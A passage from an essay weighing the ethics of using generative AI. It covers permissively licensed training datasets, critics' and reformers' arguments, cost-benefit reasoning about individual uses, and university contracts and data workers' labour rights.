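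The rivals in the table date from 2023 and 2024. Kandpal and colleagues also tested Qwen3 8B, a newer Chinese model of about the same size, and it beat Comma on most tests. Its developers had trained it on 36 trillion words and word fragments, 18 times Comma's two trillion, so the comparison shows how hard it is to find enough permitted text but is not a fair test of the licences. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat their material to reach two trillion, in some cases up to 16 times. The Common Pile has since supplied the text for TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), TinyComma outperforms other open models of its size but not the larger Comma models.

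Apertus, a project led by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, relies on a weaker kind of permission. A website can have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated programs should not copy. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, checked the January 2025 versions of these files for the websites that supplied the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, they removed its pages from all their collections, going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest. Where they couldn't find a file, they treated the text as usable. The loss was small because few sites had objected in this way, so we can't infer from it how many would have agreed. Whoever runs a site also controls its file, and may not have written the text.

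The newest version, described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), extends the original models to images and sound. The team applied the same rule to a large collection of web pages with pictures, which removed about 2% of them. Keeping only the sites in their database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%, so almost the whole collection came from sites whose wishes the team had no record of.

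After its final training, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model followed instructions better than every model that Xu and colleagues compared it with. But before that training, the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 47.3% on tests of factual knowledge and 58.3% on reasoning, mathematics and programming. A Qwen3.5 model less than half its size averaged 67.7% and 82.8%. Xu and colleagues also used Qwen, Kimi and other open-weight models to write some of the answers that Apertus learned from, and a Qwen model to judge its replies. The developers of such models seldom publish their training data. If those developers took people's work without asking, Apertus has benefited from it indirectly. Kandpal and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding text generated by other models.

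The Dutch government's GPT-NL project has the strictest policy, since it requires explicit permission to use data. TNO, the research organisation that leads the project, announced in *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) that publishers would supply archives from more than 30 news titles. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes the openly licensed part of the data, which includes 36 billion words and word fragments of Dutch that no other training collection contains. In Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), Paul Keller compares early GPT-NL scores with those of the smaller, original Apertus model on four tests in Dutch. Apertus scored higher on all four, though it has fewer parameters than GPT-NL and was not designed specifically for Dutch. GPT-NL scored barely above chance on factual knowledge.

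Keller blames GPT-NL's low scores on its developers' refusal to use the open web, but he acknowledges that this was not a controlled experiment and that the scores may improve with further training. A limited budget could also explain them. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports a public budget of €13.5 million and a team of about 25 people. KB (2026), the Dutch national library, is testing the beta version and expects a public release at the end of the year.

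A controlled comparison would keep everything the same except the licences. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) comes closer, comparing an existing model further trained on 2,657 articles with the same model further trained on only the 1,431 that had permissive licences. Accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower with the smaller set. That drop is small, but the study adapted a finished model to one task, and the drop may simply come from having about half as many articles.

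Whether tante is right therefore depends on what "capable" means. Comma matched well-known models of 2023 without using unlicensed text, so developers can make a moderately capable model without it. Nobody has made a model that rivals the best current ones without unlicensed text, and the results so far suggest that it would be difficult, but the people who tried had small budgets or short training runs. Developers can also buy permission, though Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote the training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. A company that finds this too expensive has not shown that it had to disregard consent to make its model.

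### Whether permitted data would satisfy the critics

Some people who worry about training data have welcomed these models. Willison (2025), in *Comma v0.1 1T and 2T*, said that promising models trained entirely on openly licensed text had been "a long time coming". The post *Histomat of F/OSS* calls language models useful and says the problem is power and consent. Its author finds Apertus inspiring, but the post also says that nobody should take material from creators without their knowledge or participation, and most people whose pages went into Apertus have probably never heard of it.

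Even the stricter projects are open to objection. Kandpal and colleagues admit that the owner of an openly licensed work may never have considered AI training. A teacher who shared a worksheet in 2010 gave permission for any use, but she can't have had AI training in mind, and Rochko's complaint is about what people had in mind when they shared their work. GPT-NL asked the publishers for permission, not the journalists who wrote the articles, and Keller reports that it is unclear whether those journalists will be paid. Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026) says that data owners are compensated. In Keller's account, the publishers receive nothing in advance and contributors share half of the net licence revenue, which will be very little if few people buy the model. A publisher may later withdraw its articles, but Computer Weekly explains that the team can't keep retraining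 the model on demand, so the team keeps paying the publisher until the next version comes out.

Bray thinks payment might be enough to deal with the theft. He would base the system on ASCAP and BMI, the American organisations that collect money when a radio station or concert hall plays a song and pass it on to the rights holders. If a customer paid for an answer that drew on your work, you would get a royalty. For this to work, a language model would have to produce a believable list of the sources behind each answer. Bray finds it encouraging that Google's search tool already shows links.

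Those links are weaker support than he suggests. A chatbot that searches the web can list the pages it has just fetched, but that list doesn't identify the books and articles that shaped its parameters during training. Kandpal and colleagues say researchers are still working on how to trace a model's output to its training data. Bray allows for this, and says that if nobody can assign the credit, ethical uses of AI are impossible. That goes too far, because developers could pay writers by some cruder measure, such as how much of their text they used, or train only on work whose owners had agreed.

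Royalties would also fail to address the disregard for consent. A novelist who never wanted her books in a model might still object after being paid. Keller proposes a levy on the revenue of all commercial models trained on public information, and he acknowledges that creators would be paid but would give up the right to refuse. This might satisfy Bray's complaint about theft, but it would formally abolish the consent that tante accuses developers of disregarding.

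Bray still sees no path to ethical AI, because royalties don't address energy use or the class war. He says he might change his mind if generative AI caught on only in a few fields such as programming and mathematics. The harm to the climate might then be tolerable, and voters might elect governments that restrain the companies until they deal with these problems. His objections are therefore to the present industry, and a different industry could meet them. Some of Rochko's objections would remain even then, because a publicly owned model with paid contributors could still weaken the skills of people who rely on it.

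### Dividing up "AI"

Bender and Muldowney suggest leaving the middle ground by no longer treating "AI" as one thing. Companies sell many unrelated technologies under that name, and someone who uses one doesn't need to defend the others. Their example is optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a page into searchable text. Bender recently talked to someone who counted it as generative AI. Journalists were using it long before chatbots, and its usefulness to a historian scanning old letters is not a reason to use ChatGPT.

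They call a related habit "wishcasting". Someone hears that scientists in another field made a discovery with "AI" and asks how anybody could still be against AI. Suppose a hospital has a program, trained only on labelled X-rays, that finds tumours early. That program's success doesn't justify a student having a chatbot write her essay, because the chatbot is a different system.

This advice removes much undeserved credit, but not the credit that language models have earned themselves, such as for the code that impressed Bray. It is also harder to apply when one model does many jobs. Apertus 1.5, for example, reads documents, transcribes speech and answers questions with the same parameters. In such cases it is more useful to ask, as Bender and Muldowney also do, what else could meet the need. The historian's letters count in a chatbot's favour if only the chatbot can make out the handwriting,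 but they don't justify using one if an ordinary scanning program reads them equally well.

Critics should separate the harms of different models and uses as carefully as the benefits. Someone who objects to copying books without permission can't make that objection to Comma. Rochko says he is criticizing large language models, but one of his complaints is about fake cat videos. That is an objection to making such videos, and it doesn't apply to someone who uses a chatbot to check her grammar.

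## The view that the good these tools can do justifies using them

Someone can accept most criticisms of generative AI and still think that a nurse with no interpreter should use a chatbot to translate a patient's discharge instructions. The nurse could argue that the translation does more good than harm. She could also argue that language models as a whole will do more good than harm, for instance by helping scientists cure diseases. Or she could argue that refusing to use the chatbot would harm the patient, who would go home not knowing which pills to take.

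People often move from one of these claims to another, but each needs its own evidence. The translation could help the patient or be wrong about the pills, whether the technology goes on to cure cancer or turns out badly for the world. Whether refusing would harm the patient depends on what other help the hospital can find.

### The good and harm of a single use

Levenstrong (2026), in *Is Using AI in Ministry Morally Defensible At All?*, writes as a parish priest answering colleagues who think no minister may use language models in church work. He points out that he has to show only that some uses are acceptable under some conditions. For any particular use, the sum to work out is:

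net good = value of the use − value of the best alternative − harm the use adds

The value of the use is the good it does, allowing for the chance that the output is wrong. The best alternative is the best thing the person could do without the model, such as asking a colleague, using older software, doing the job herself or leaving it undone. Any harm the alternative does reduces its value. The harm the use adds includes the effects of the electricity and water it takes and of any support it gives the company. It excludes the harm already done in making the model, which is the same whether or not she uses the model.

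The table applies this to the nurse, using invented numbers.

| Nurse's best alternative | Value of chatbot's translation | Value of alternative | Added harm | Net good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures and an English leaflet | 60 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| A leaflet in the patient's language that covers most of the instructions | 60 | 57 | 5 | −2 |
| A telephone interpreter | 60 | 80 | 5 | −25 |

The chatbot does the same amount of good in every row, and always far more good than harm. The nurse should use it if her only alternative is gestures, but not if she can phone an interpreter, who would do the job better. The translated leaflet is slightly less useful than the chatbot, but it is the better choice because the chatbot's 3 extra points of value aren't worth 5 points of harm. People who say that a chatbot helped them are usually reporting only the value of using it.

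The formula also helps assess another of Levenstrong's arguments. He points out that colleagues who condemn language models drive cars, take flights and use smartphones, and he thinks the models are not significantly worse. That may expose an inconsistency, though a colleague could resolve it by flying less. But even when two technologies do equal harm, one may be easier to do without. A priest may need a car to reach a dying parishioner, but he can write the parish newsletter without a language model.

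In *Journal tags*, the web developer Jeremy Keith agrees that language models can be useful, but he refuses to use them because he doesn't think the usefulness outweighs the ethical problems in how companies train them. The formula leaves out most of that harm because it has already happened. But Keith also says that companies won't behave better if customers reward them for behaving badly. Each use adds to that reward, so it does belong in the formula, although people disagree about how much one customer matters. If Keith objects to profiting from a wrong at all, the formula doesn't capture his objection. Using the formula also means assuming that a gain to the patient can make up for harm to somebody else, which is a moral claim that arithmetic can't establish.

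### Sloan and Bjarnason on "super science"

In *Is it okay?*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2025) weighs the technology as a whole. He asks whether it is acceptable to build language models from what he calls Everything, meaning nearly all the writing publicly available online and probably some pirated material. He rejects the defense that a model merely learns from books as people do, because no reader could answer a million strangers at once. He also rejects critics' appeals to copyright law, which he thinks is flawed.

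Sloan estimates that about 90% of a model's value comes from "Everything", the mass of writing people have produced, and the rest from software and chips, though he would accept an estimate of half. Because of that debt, he thinks whether it was okay to build the models depends on what they do. If they mainly produce text and pictures that crowd out human work, it was not okay, because they would be undermining the shared body of work they came from. But if some future version helps to cure many diseases, then "it is okay, all of it", even if it wrecks the arts as we know them. He says artists would find new forms, and nobody could reasonably prefer the present state of the media to the end of most cancers.

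He calls this prospect "super science" and puts its chance above 10% but below 50%, mainly because language models have so far avoided the difficulties of the physical world. He thinks general models such as Claude are probably okay, but image generators probably aren't, since they only make more images. He also thinks translation might justify language models even without super science. He considers code "basically settled", because it is only a step towards a finished product and because people who share open-source code have long expected others to reuse it in surprising ways. He believes the models have already done a profound public good by opening programming to new groups of people. *Are LLMs inherently unethical?*, an essay that also defends language models, lists programming among their "really bad uses". So people who agree that benefits can justify a model may still disagree about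 which benefits are real.

Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer who wrote a book on the risks of generative AI, rejects nearly every step of this argument in *Knowledge tech that's subtly wrong is more dangerous*. He says there is "no path from language modelling to super-science". The statistical models that give scientists results are models of measurements, while a language model is a model of text, which is itself an inaccurate picture of the world. He also thinks the harm grows as more people use language models, because the models make mistakes in the formal prose that readers associate with accuracy, so the mistakes go unnoticed at each stage of work and accumulate. He compares this to homeopathy, which does limited damage when a few cranks practise it and much more when half the medical profession does.

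In *Science fiction* (2025), published a day after his first essay, Sloan accepts that super science is science fiction, but he says a computer program that could hold a fluent conversation was also science fiction three years earlier. Even the developers did not foresee how readily language models would become general reasoners, so he doubts anyone can be certain what the models will never do. He says he would reconsider if a few years passed with no sign of a meaningful contribution to science, and he wonders what evidence might make Bjarnason reconsider.

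In *Now I'm disappointed*, Bjarnason argued that research had made fluent chatbots a plausible prediction by 2019, whereas no research pointed to AI super-scientists. He thought it more plausible that Tesla would build a cold fusion reactor before 2030. He called waiting a few years "a deeply unserious position to take", because technology companies would spend those years attacking labour, universities and the media.

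By October 2025, Sloan thought the odds of super science were low and had fallen since his first estimate (*Clarity*, 2025). In *Have I hardened against LLMs?* (2026), Bjarnason says his view of the technology has barely changed in four years and that speech transcription is pretty much the only useful thing to come out of it. He feels like someone who published a long list of the dangers of lead paint, only for manufacturers to notice that the paint might be 5% cheaper.

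In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long. Alpöge published it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

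Bjarnason was therefore wrong to rule out a path from language modelling to major discoveries. The proof is also the sign of a contribution that Sloan said he was waiting for. But he was hoping for cures, and his doubts about the physical world still apply, because a proof doesn't need a laboratory or patients. Bjarnason's worry about hidden mistakes also still holds outside mathematics. Lean rejects a false step however convincing it looks, but nobody has a program that can do the same for a doctor's letter. In his post about the proof, *The human voice* (2026), Sloan praises the warmth of Alpöge's announcement but doesn't return to whether building the models was okay.

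### Potential good and actual good

Sloan moves from a potential good, which a tool might do, to an actual good, which it has already done, like the proof. He says that building the models is okay if super science "is a possibility" and then gives the example of a model that really does deliver cures. Most people would be glad of the cures, but the possibility of them is worth less.

The usual way to discount a possible good is to multiply its value by its probability. Suppose, with invented values, that super science would be worth 1,000 points and that the harms on the way to it are certain and total 300. Sloan's original range of 10% to 50% gives super science a discounted value of between 100 and 500 points. That value outweighs the harms only if the probability is above 30%, so Sloan's range is too wide to settle the question even if everyone accepts the values.

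The 1,000 points should also include only the good that would not have happened otherwise. If researchers would have found the same cures five years later, or with specialised models that did less harm, only the difference counts as a benefit of the language models. The probability has to come from evidence. Otherwise a defender could justify any amount of harm by imagining a larger benefit, and the companies that describe the benefit are also using it to raise money. Alpöge's proof is a reason to raise the estimated probability, though more for mathematics than for medicine.

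A promise that is always a few years from coming true is also worth less than it seems, because each year of waiting adds to the harm. Sloan makes a similar complaint in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* (2026). He takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a program that can do many kinds of task. He suspects that companies hesitate to say they have built it because waiting gives them "the luxury of an ever-receding goal" and a reason to ask for more money and electricity. He proposes that everyone else declare that AGI has arrived, so that people look at what the technology already does.

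### From a cure to an ordinary email

Even if the chance of super science is high enough to justify building language models, it is unclear why that should permit someone to use one to draft an email.

Sometimes a different technology did the good that is credited to generative AI, as in the wishcasting that Bender and Muldowney describe. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report for climate campaign groups, Joshi (2026) examined 154 claims that AI reduces emissions, taken from eight prominent sources such as company sustainability reports. Only four concerned general chatbots and similar consumer products, and all four came from one Microsoft document. One of them was that an AI assistant helps people write code faster. The other 150 were mostly about older methods, such as forecasting wind or analysing satellite pictures, though Joshi also included narrow generative systems, such as a chatbot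 trained only on climate reports. He quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who says that the benefit of a bicycle doesn't justify building a rocket just because both are transport.

Keith accuses Sloan of this confusion. In *Clarity*, Sloan agrees that it is common but denies making it, saying he always meant language models that would plan and carry out research themselves. The Riemann proof supports him, because Claude is also the chatbot that Anthropic sells for everyday tasks such as writing emails. Even so, a headline like Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits everything that companies sell as AI, including image generators that had no part in the proof.

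A person who uses Claude for email might say that her subscription helps fund the research. It probably does, very slightly. But if she pays for a millionth of the company's work and claims a millionth of the credit for a cure, she should also accept a millionth of the blame for any harm the company does, rather than dismiss her share as too small to matter. If she wants to pay for cures, she could also give the money to medical research.

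Her data and her demand connect her use to these benefits even more weakly. The company may train a later model on her conversations, but an email rescheduling a meeting won't help anyone find a drug. Her use adds to the demand that leads investors to fund larger models, which scientists may also use. But it also encourages companies to build whatever sells, which may be a better email assistant.

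The promise of a cure could help her in another way. Much of the case against using a model depends on the claim that companies did wrong when they built it from other people's work. If Sloan is right that enough good would make this acceptable, that part of the case fails, even if her own use contributes nothing to a cure. But writing her email with the chatbot would still use electricity, and the good that models do elsewhere doesn't justify wasting it. She should still compare using the chatbot with writing three sentences herself.

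### Whether refusing harms people who need help

The argument against refusing to use these tools starts with people who have a serious need and no other source of help. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that 137 million Americans live in areas with an official shortage of mental health professionals, and that people without care may feel that a chatbot is better than nothing. *Are LLMs inherently unethical?* lists therapy for people who can't get, afford or trust a therapist as one of the good uses of language models.

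The blog post *Is AI Better Than Nothing?* (2024) makes this argument by analogy with drug trials. Researchers sometimes stop a trial early because the drug works so well that continuing to withhold it from the comparison group would be wrong. According to the post, this happens in only 1.7% of trials. The post applies the same idea to students who can't get counselling and suggests that people who reject AI therapy out of hand overlook what these students lose.

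The comparison is a good one, but researchers stop a trial because they have strong evidence that the drug works, and the argument lacks such evidence. The patients' need is no substitute for it. Even when patients have a fatal disease and no treatment, doctors test new drugs on them before prescribing the drugs widely, because a drug can make people worse. DB Recovery Resources' *A chatbot therapist could be worse than no therapist* points to a paper in which Nir Eisikovits, who directs an applied ethics centre at UMass Boston, raises the objection in that title. If he is right about a particular chatbot, using it would do more harm than good.

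Sometimes the best alternative to a generative AI tool is a simpler aid. BBC Science Focus' *Rise of the therapy chatbots* calls wider access to therapy valuable but says nobody yet knows whether it is worth the risks. In the meantime, it suggests a journal, a mood-tracking app, or a program like ELIZA, an early chatbot that mostly answered people with simple questions. If a journal helps a student nearly as much as a chatbot would, she loses little by going without the chatbot.

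Some critics object that people who justify generative AI by the needs it meets never seriously consider refusing it. Shah et al. (2026), in *Refusing Educational Technology*, criticise "critical optimism", the view that a harmful technology can still be repurposed to benefit minoritized communities. They think this view lets generative AI spread through education unchecked, because its supporters look for better ways to use the technology and never ask whether to use it at all. The complaint is fair when supporters skip that question, but it doesn't apply to someone who has compared using the tool with not using it and found that it helps. A milder article published by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, accepts that many people turn to ChatGPT because of "a legitimate need", and aims to make saying no a real option without banning the tool.

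It also matters whether people are refusing only for themselves or for others too. A novelist who won't use a chatbot for her own books gives up only her own convenience. The nurse owes her patient instructions he can understand, so if the chatbot is reliable enough and she has nothing better, her refusal could leave him with less than he is owed. A university that blocks a counselling chatbot also decides for other people, but nobody can say it harms its students without knowing whether those who use the chatbot do better than those who keep a journal while they wait for a counsellor.

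## The view that people should use the tools and reform how they are made

Reformers agree with the critics that AI companies have behaved badly, but would rather change the companies than give up the tools. In February 2026, a man's search for typos started an argument about this among three bloggers.

In *Six years of Pluralistic*, the novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow explains how he publishes his blog. He reposts each day's text by hand on several other sites, and a mistake takes about ten times as long to fix at each later stage. So he first runs the text through Ollama, a program that runs language models on his laptop, with the instruction "find typos". It catches three or four a day, including some that a simple spellchecker would miss, such as "of top of everything else". About half of the errors it reports are false alarms, which he ignores.

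Doctorow expected some readers to be offended, and he called their attitude "purity culture", which he thinks reduces politics to careful shopping. Anyone who avoids technology with immoral origins, he says, would have to give up silicon chips, because the racist William Shockley co-invented the transistor. They would also have to give up satellites, because the rockets that launch them descend from one that Wernher von Braun designed for the Nazis and slaves built. Doctorow thinks it is better to take a technology away from such people by making free and open versions of it.

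Two days later the German technology critic tante replied in *Acting ethically in an imperfect world*. Hähnel, in *A Critique Of A Critique (Of LLMs And Technology Critique In General)*, quotes tante's main complaint, that Doctorow attacks "a ridiculous made-up figure". Most critics, tante says, object to specific things about how companies make and run the models, and don't demand purity. Brennan Brown similarly replies in *An Open Letter to Cory Doctorow* that people oppose generative AI for the harm it is doing now, not because its creators are bad people.

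This answers the example of Shockley, whose racism had no part in making chips. It doesn't fully answer the example of the rocket. Enslaving the people who built it was a wrong done in making it, like mistreating data workers, yet hardly anyone thinks it wrong to use a satellite. But that slavery ended in 1945, and using a satellite today doesn't encourage anyone to enslave rocket builders, whereas paying for a chatbot may encourage its maker to treat its next data workers as it treated the last.

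tante also accused Doctorow of a double standard, because he refuses on principle to open an account on the social network Bluesky. Doctorow's reason is that signing up would permanently bind him to terms he considers dangerous. But he plans to run a Bluesky server of his own, so he treats Bluesky much as he treats language models: he avoids the company's service and runs the technology on his own machine. He is therefore more consistent than tante allows. He still has no good reason to call other people purists, since many of them refuse ChatGPT because of what its owner does, which is also why he refuses Bluesky.

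They disagree less about using a model to check for typos. tante concedes that many of the usual criticisms hardly apply to Doctorow's use. As Hähnel reads the essay, tante would accept a user who said that she knew the criticisms, needed the tool for her work, and limited the harm by choosing a small open-weight model and checking its output. Brown would also accept someone who had honestly weighed the harms and decided to use the tool. That position is close to the middle ground that Bender and Muldowney call untenable.

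### Hong on machines and their owners

The software developer Hong Minhee replied to Doctorow and tante in *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world*. Hong thinks both make the mistake of judging the technology morally and then accepting or rejecting it. Hong starts instead from Karl Marx's discussion in *Capital* of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines. Marx said that workers needed time to learn to distinguish machinery from its use by capital, and to attack that use instead of the machines. In Hong's reading, the workers were right to be angry, but the machines lengthened their working days because of who owned the machines and why. Hong would therefore ask who owns a language model, whose labour maintains it, who takes the profit, and whether people can change any of this.

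Hong had already applied this to programmers in *Histomat of F/OSS*. Hong is happy for companies to train models on Hong's code, but does not want the models to belong only to those companies, and proposed new software licences to prevent that. Such a licence has force only if the law requires developers to have permission to train on the code. Some readers called the proposal naive, and Hong partly agrees. The later essay adds that regulators could compel companies to release their models, or public bodies could build their own. According to Hong, tante considers only building a rival to GPT from scratch, which would cost billions of dollars and do the same environmental damage. Switzerland's Apertus and the Dutch GPT-NL show that a public body can build a model for much less, though neither performs nearly as well as the best commercial models.

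Marx's distinction works well for complaints about jobs and profits, but less well for the complaint about training material. A loom contains none of the weavers' cloth, so a change of owner could remove most of their objections to it. But a novelist who never agreed to have her books used for training could object just as much to a publicly owned model. Hong replies that people also absorb text all their lives without asking permission, but Sloan rejects that comparison because a model works on a far larger scale.

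Hong also argues from personal experience. Hong's first language is Korean, and ordinary machine translation loses the unstated premises and fine distinctions in an essay like tante's. tante's website also appears to feed nonsense to programs that collect text for language models. So Hong copied the essay by hand and gave it to a language model to follow it. tante had argued that language models cut readers off from authors. For Hong, a model was the only practical way to reach this author, and blocking the models widened the gap between readers who are fluent in English and those who aren't.

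This is one person's report, but it is a good argument against a general duty to refuse. Like the nurse, Hong had a serious use and a poor alternative, since few people will pay a translator for a blog post. Hong's experience also suggests that fluent English speakers who argue about refusal may underestimate what others would lose by refusing. Hähnel makes a similar point about work by quoting Ron Jeffries, a retired programmer who dislikes language models but says he is lucky not to need software work to eat. Hähnel himself proposes only that people tell employers that shorter requests and fewer automated agents save money, since these changes will also reduce electricity use.

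Hong's experience is a reason to use a model, but it doesn't show that using one helps to reform anything. In a post about the essays, Hong calls boycotting "passive resistance" and says it can't by itself break the companies' hold. Hong may be right, but using a model without pushing for reform can't break that hold either.

### What running a model at home changes

Doctorow's way of using a model is the easiest for a reformer to defend. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home usually pays the developer nothing and keeps her conversations private, though she still relies on whatever the developer did to train it. Her computer may use more electricity per word than a data centre that handles many requests together, but she adds nothing to the demand for new data centres. A company that publishes its model for free also earns little from one more download.

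She can also choose which model to run. Doctorow doesn't say which of the many models Ollama supports he uses, so his readers can't judge whose work or labour went into it. A reformer who cares about consent has a reason to choose a model like Comma, whose developers used only openly licensed text, if it does the job well enough. She should also look at the software. Brown says that Ollama belongs to a venture-backed company that relied on llama.cpp, a free program made by other people, and for over a year left out the copyright notice that llama.cpp's licence requires.

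For harder tasks, a small local model may not be good enough. The Media Economies Design Lab's *Beyond Binary Ethics in AI Discourse* describes an attempt at the University of Colorado to build an ethical research assistant called Genly. The lab tried two small models, Gemma and Llama, through Ollama and dropped them because they could do too little. It settled on a paid service that runs on renewable energy, but the service uses a model from OpenAI, whose training probably involved what the lab wanted to avoid. The developer also used Claude to write some of Genly's code. Some people whose work is in the lab's archives dislike AI, so the developer thinks the lab must get their explicit consent before it opens Genly to the public.

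The developer nonetheless concludes that refusal is "a performance of purity", because it is easy to give up something one doesn't use and because refusing won't stop the people who build AI without scruples. The developer points out that somebody is working on almost every complaint. There is clean power for running models, a collection of legally safe training text, and a framework for treating data workers fairly. But the lab tried for a semester and had not combined them in one working tool. A person who needs something as capable as Genly today has to accept some of the wrongs or go without.

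### De Fine Licht's programme for universities

A university has more money and influence than a blogger, so it might do more to change the companies. Karl de Fine Licht, a philosopher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, argued in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (2024) that universities are sometimes morally justified in banning student use. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* (2025), he re-examined the case for a ban and found it weak, partly because he thinks one university's effect on the harms is negligible, and partly because the same reasoning would also rule out computers.

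He would have universities buy tools from companies that treat workers fairly and limit their environmental damage, and pay for emission cuts to offset the rest. Universities would give students licensed tools that protect their privacy, and teach them when to use these tools and when not to. Students in courses meant to teach writing would take a supervised exam without AI. Universities would also work together to press AI companies to treat data workers better.

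De Fine Licht also argues that bans drive students to use AI in secret, where they get no guidance and the poorest rely on free tools with weak privacy protection. This is plausible, but his evidence that bans cause hidden use comes from industry, not from universities. Some hidden use also wouldn't show that a ban had failed, because total use might still have fallen. He admits this uncertainty when he discusses water, saying that students under a ban might use the tools less or just as much. To settle the question, someone would have to measure use at similar universities with and without a ban.

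Joint pressure is the most important part of the programme because it is the part that could help people outside the university. De Fine Licht thinks universities are well placed to apply it because AI companies want them as customers and need their graduates, and many companies have published ethical policies that a university can hold them to. However, in *Should Universities Restrict Generative AI?*, a summary of the paper, he doubts that AI development would change even if every university banned the tools. Companies normally listen to customers because those customers might leave, so if an AI company would hardly notice losing every university, it is unclear why it should listen to the universities that keep using its tools.

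He could reply that the universities would be asking for much less. A company that won't slow its research to please them might still pay its raters a few dollars more an hour, especially if it wants to recruit their students. That depends on whether universities ask, and de Fine Licht expects many to fall short, particularly in choosing licences and speaking up for workers.

### What universities have asked for

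Two large deals in California give some idea of how universities bargain. The Chinese technology writer 科技小蘑菇 (2026) reports in *美国大学AI实验* that California State University agreed in February 2025 to pay OpenAI $16.9 million to provide ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities, to more than 500,000 students and staff. Staff petitioned against the deal, arguing among other things that the product hardly differed from free ChatGPT apart from its privacy and security features. The university still renewed for three years at $13 million a year. Hyson (2026) reports in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* that students at the San Diego campus were still protesting in October.

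In November the separate University of California system signed its own deal with OpenAI. Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026) reports a price of $1.2 million a year. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that the deal covers all students and faculty, and that faculty called it "unwise".

The University of California pays less than a tenth as much per year as California State. The contracts may differ in what they include, but the gap suggests that a university can get a good price when it wants one. The privacy features, which de Fine Licht recommends, are also a gain. However, privacy and low prices benefit the university and its own students. De Fine Licht also asks universities to bargain for strangers, such as a data worker in Nairobi, but the University of California's announced aims were wider access and lower costs.

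A university that wanted to help data workers would first have to find out who they are. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the research organisation SOMO, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 outside companies for data work. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which of these suppliers they had used for their models. Amazon also recommends data-work firms to its cloud customers. It checks the firms' computer security, but Silva found no sign that it checks how they treat workers. So a university can't yet buy ethically the way it might buy fair-trade coffee. It could require a list of suppliers as part of the contract, and Silva urges governments to use their purchasing to demand this kind of openness.

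### What workers and governments have won

Data workers have won some improvements, but these haven't always lasted. Silva describes American workers who helped to train Google's Gemini models through a firm called Appen. After they complained and organised with the support of the Alphabet Workers Union, their pay rose from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later, in 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen and said it would move the work to new suppliers. Appen, which had received about 30% of its revenue from Google, cut at least 100 jobs. Google said its reason was efficiency, and the timing doesn't prove that the pay rise influenced the decision. In 2025 another Google contractor, GlobalLogic, dismissed workers who had raised concerns about pay and conditions.

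When workers win better terms from a contractor, the AI company can switch to another. This gives some support to de Fine Licht's programme, because universities buy directly from the AI companies and could demand terms that apply to every contractor. It also makes outside scrutiny valuable. Fairwork, a research project that rates platforms, assessed four of the 30 firms on Silva's list and gave each less than five out of ten. Appen has since told SOMO that it pays everyone at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. If so, that is an improvement, though none of the four firms guaranteed a living wage when Fairwork assessed them.

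Other contractors' staff have won formal agreements. Fortune's *Google contract staff reach union deal banning keystroke monitoring* (2024) reports that people who worked on Google Help for the consultancy Accenture won a contract that stops it from tracking their keystrokes and gives them six weeks' paid leave to look for new work if it cuts their jobs. Most of the original group had already lost their jobs by the time the workers ratified the contract. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Activision QA Workers Win Solid Gains In First Union Contract* describes a stronger result from December 2026. More than 260 video game testers at a studio owned by Microsoft won pay rises and protections concerning generative AI, less than two months after they voted to authorise a strike. They test games rather than label data, but they won these terms from a company that sells AI.

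Among creators, journalists have had some success. CJR's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights* reports a union win for journalists at ABC and describes how dozens of staff at *The Atlantic* demanded contract protections after the magazine made a deal with OpenAI. Contracts like these can restrain a publisher, but they don't protect a freelance novelist whose books a developer copied without permission.

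Workers, not customers of AI companies, won the improvements in all of these cases, by organising and sometimes by threatening to stop work. More workers are now trying to organise. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports that over a hundred people joined the first online meeting of Data Workers United, a global network, in late November. Data workers' contracts often forbid them to talk about their work, so the network's first task is to put them in touch with one another. It points to works councils at TikTok and two outsourcing firms in Germany, and to a data labellers' association in Kenya, as examples to follow.

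Governments may achieve more than either group. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) says the convention covers people who find work through online platforms, including those who label data or moderate content. They would have the right to organise, bargain together and have a safe workplace, even if the platform calls them self-employed. This would protect the workers whichever contractor an AI company chose, as long as the contractor used a platform in a country that applied the rules.

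The convention binds only countries that ratify it, so people who want to help data workers can press their governments to ratify it. People who refuse to use generative AI can do this just as well as people who use it every day, so supporting ratification is good but doesn't justify using a chatbot.

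## Whether one person's use makes a difference to the harm

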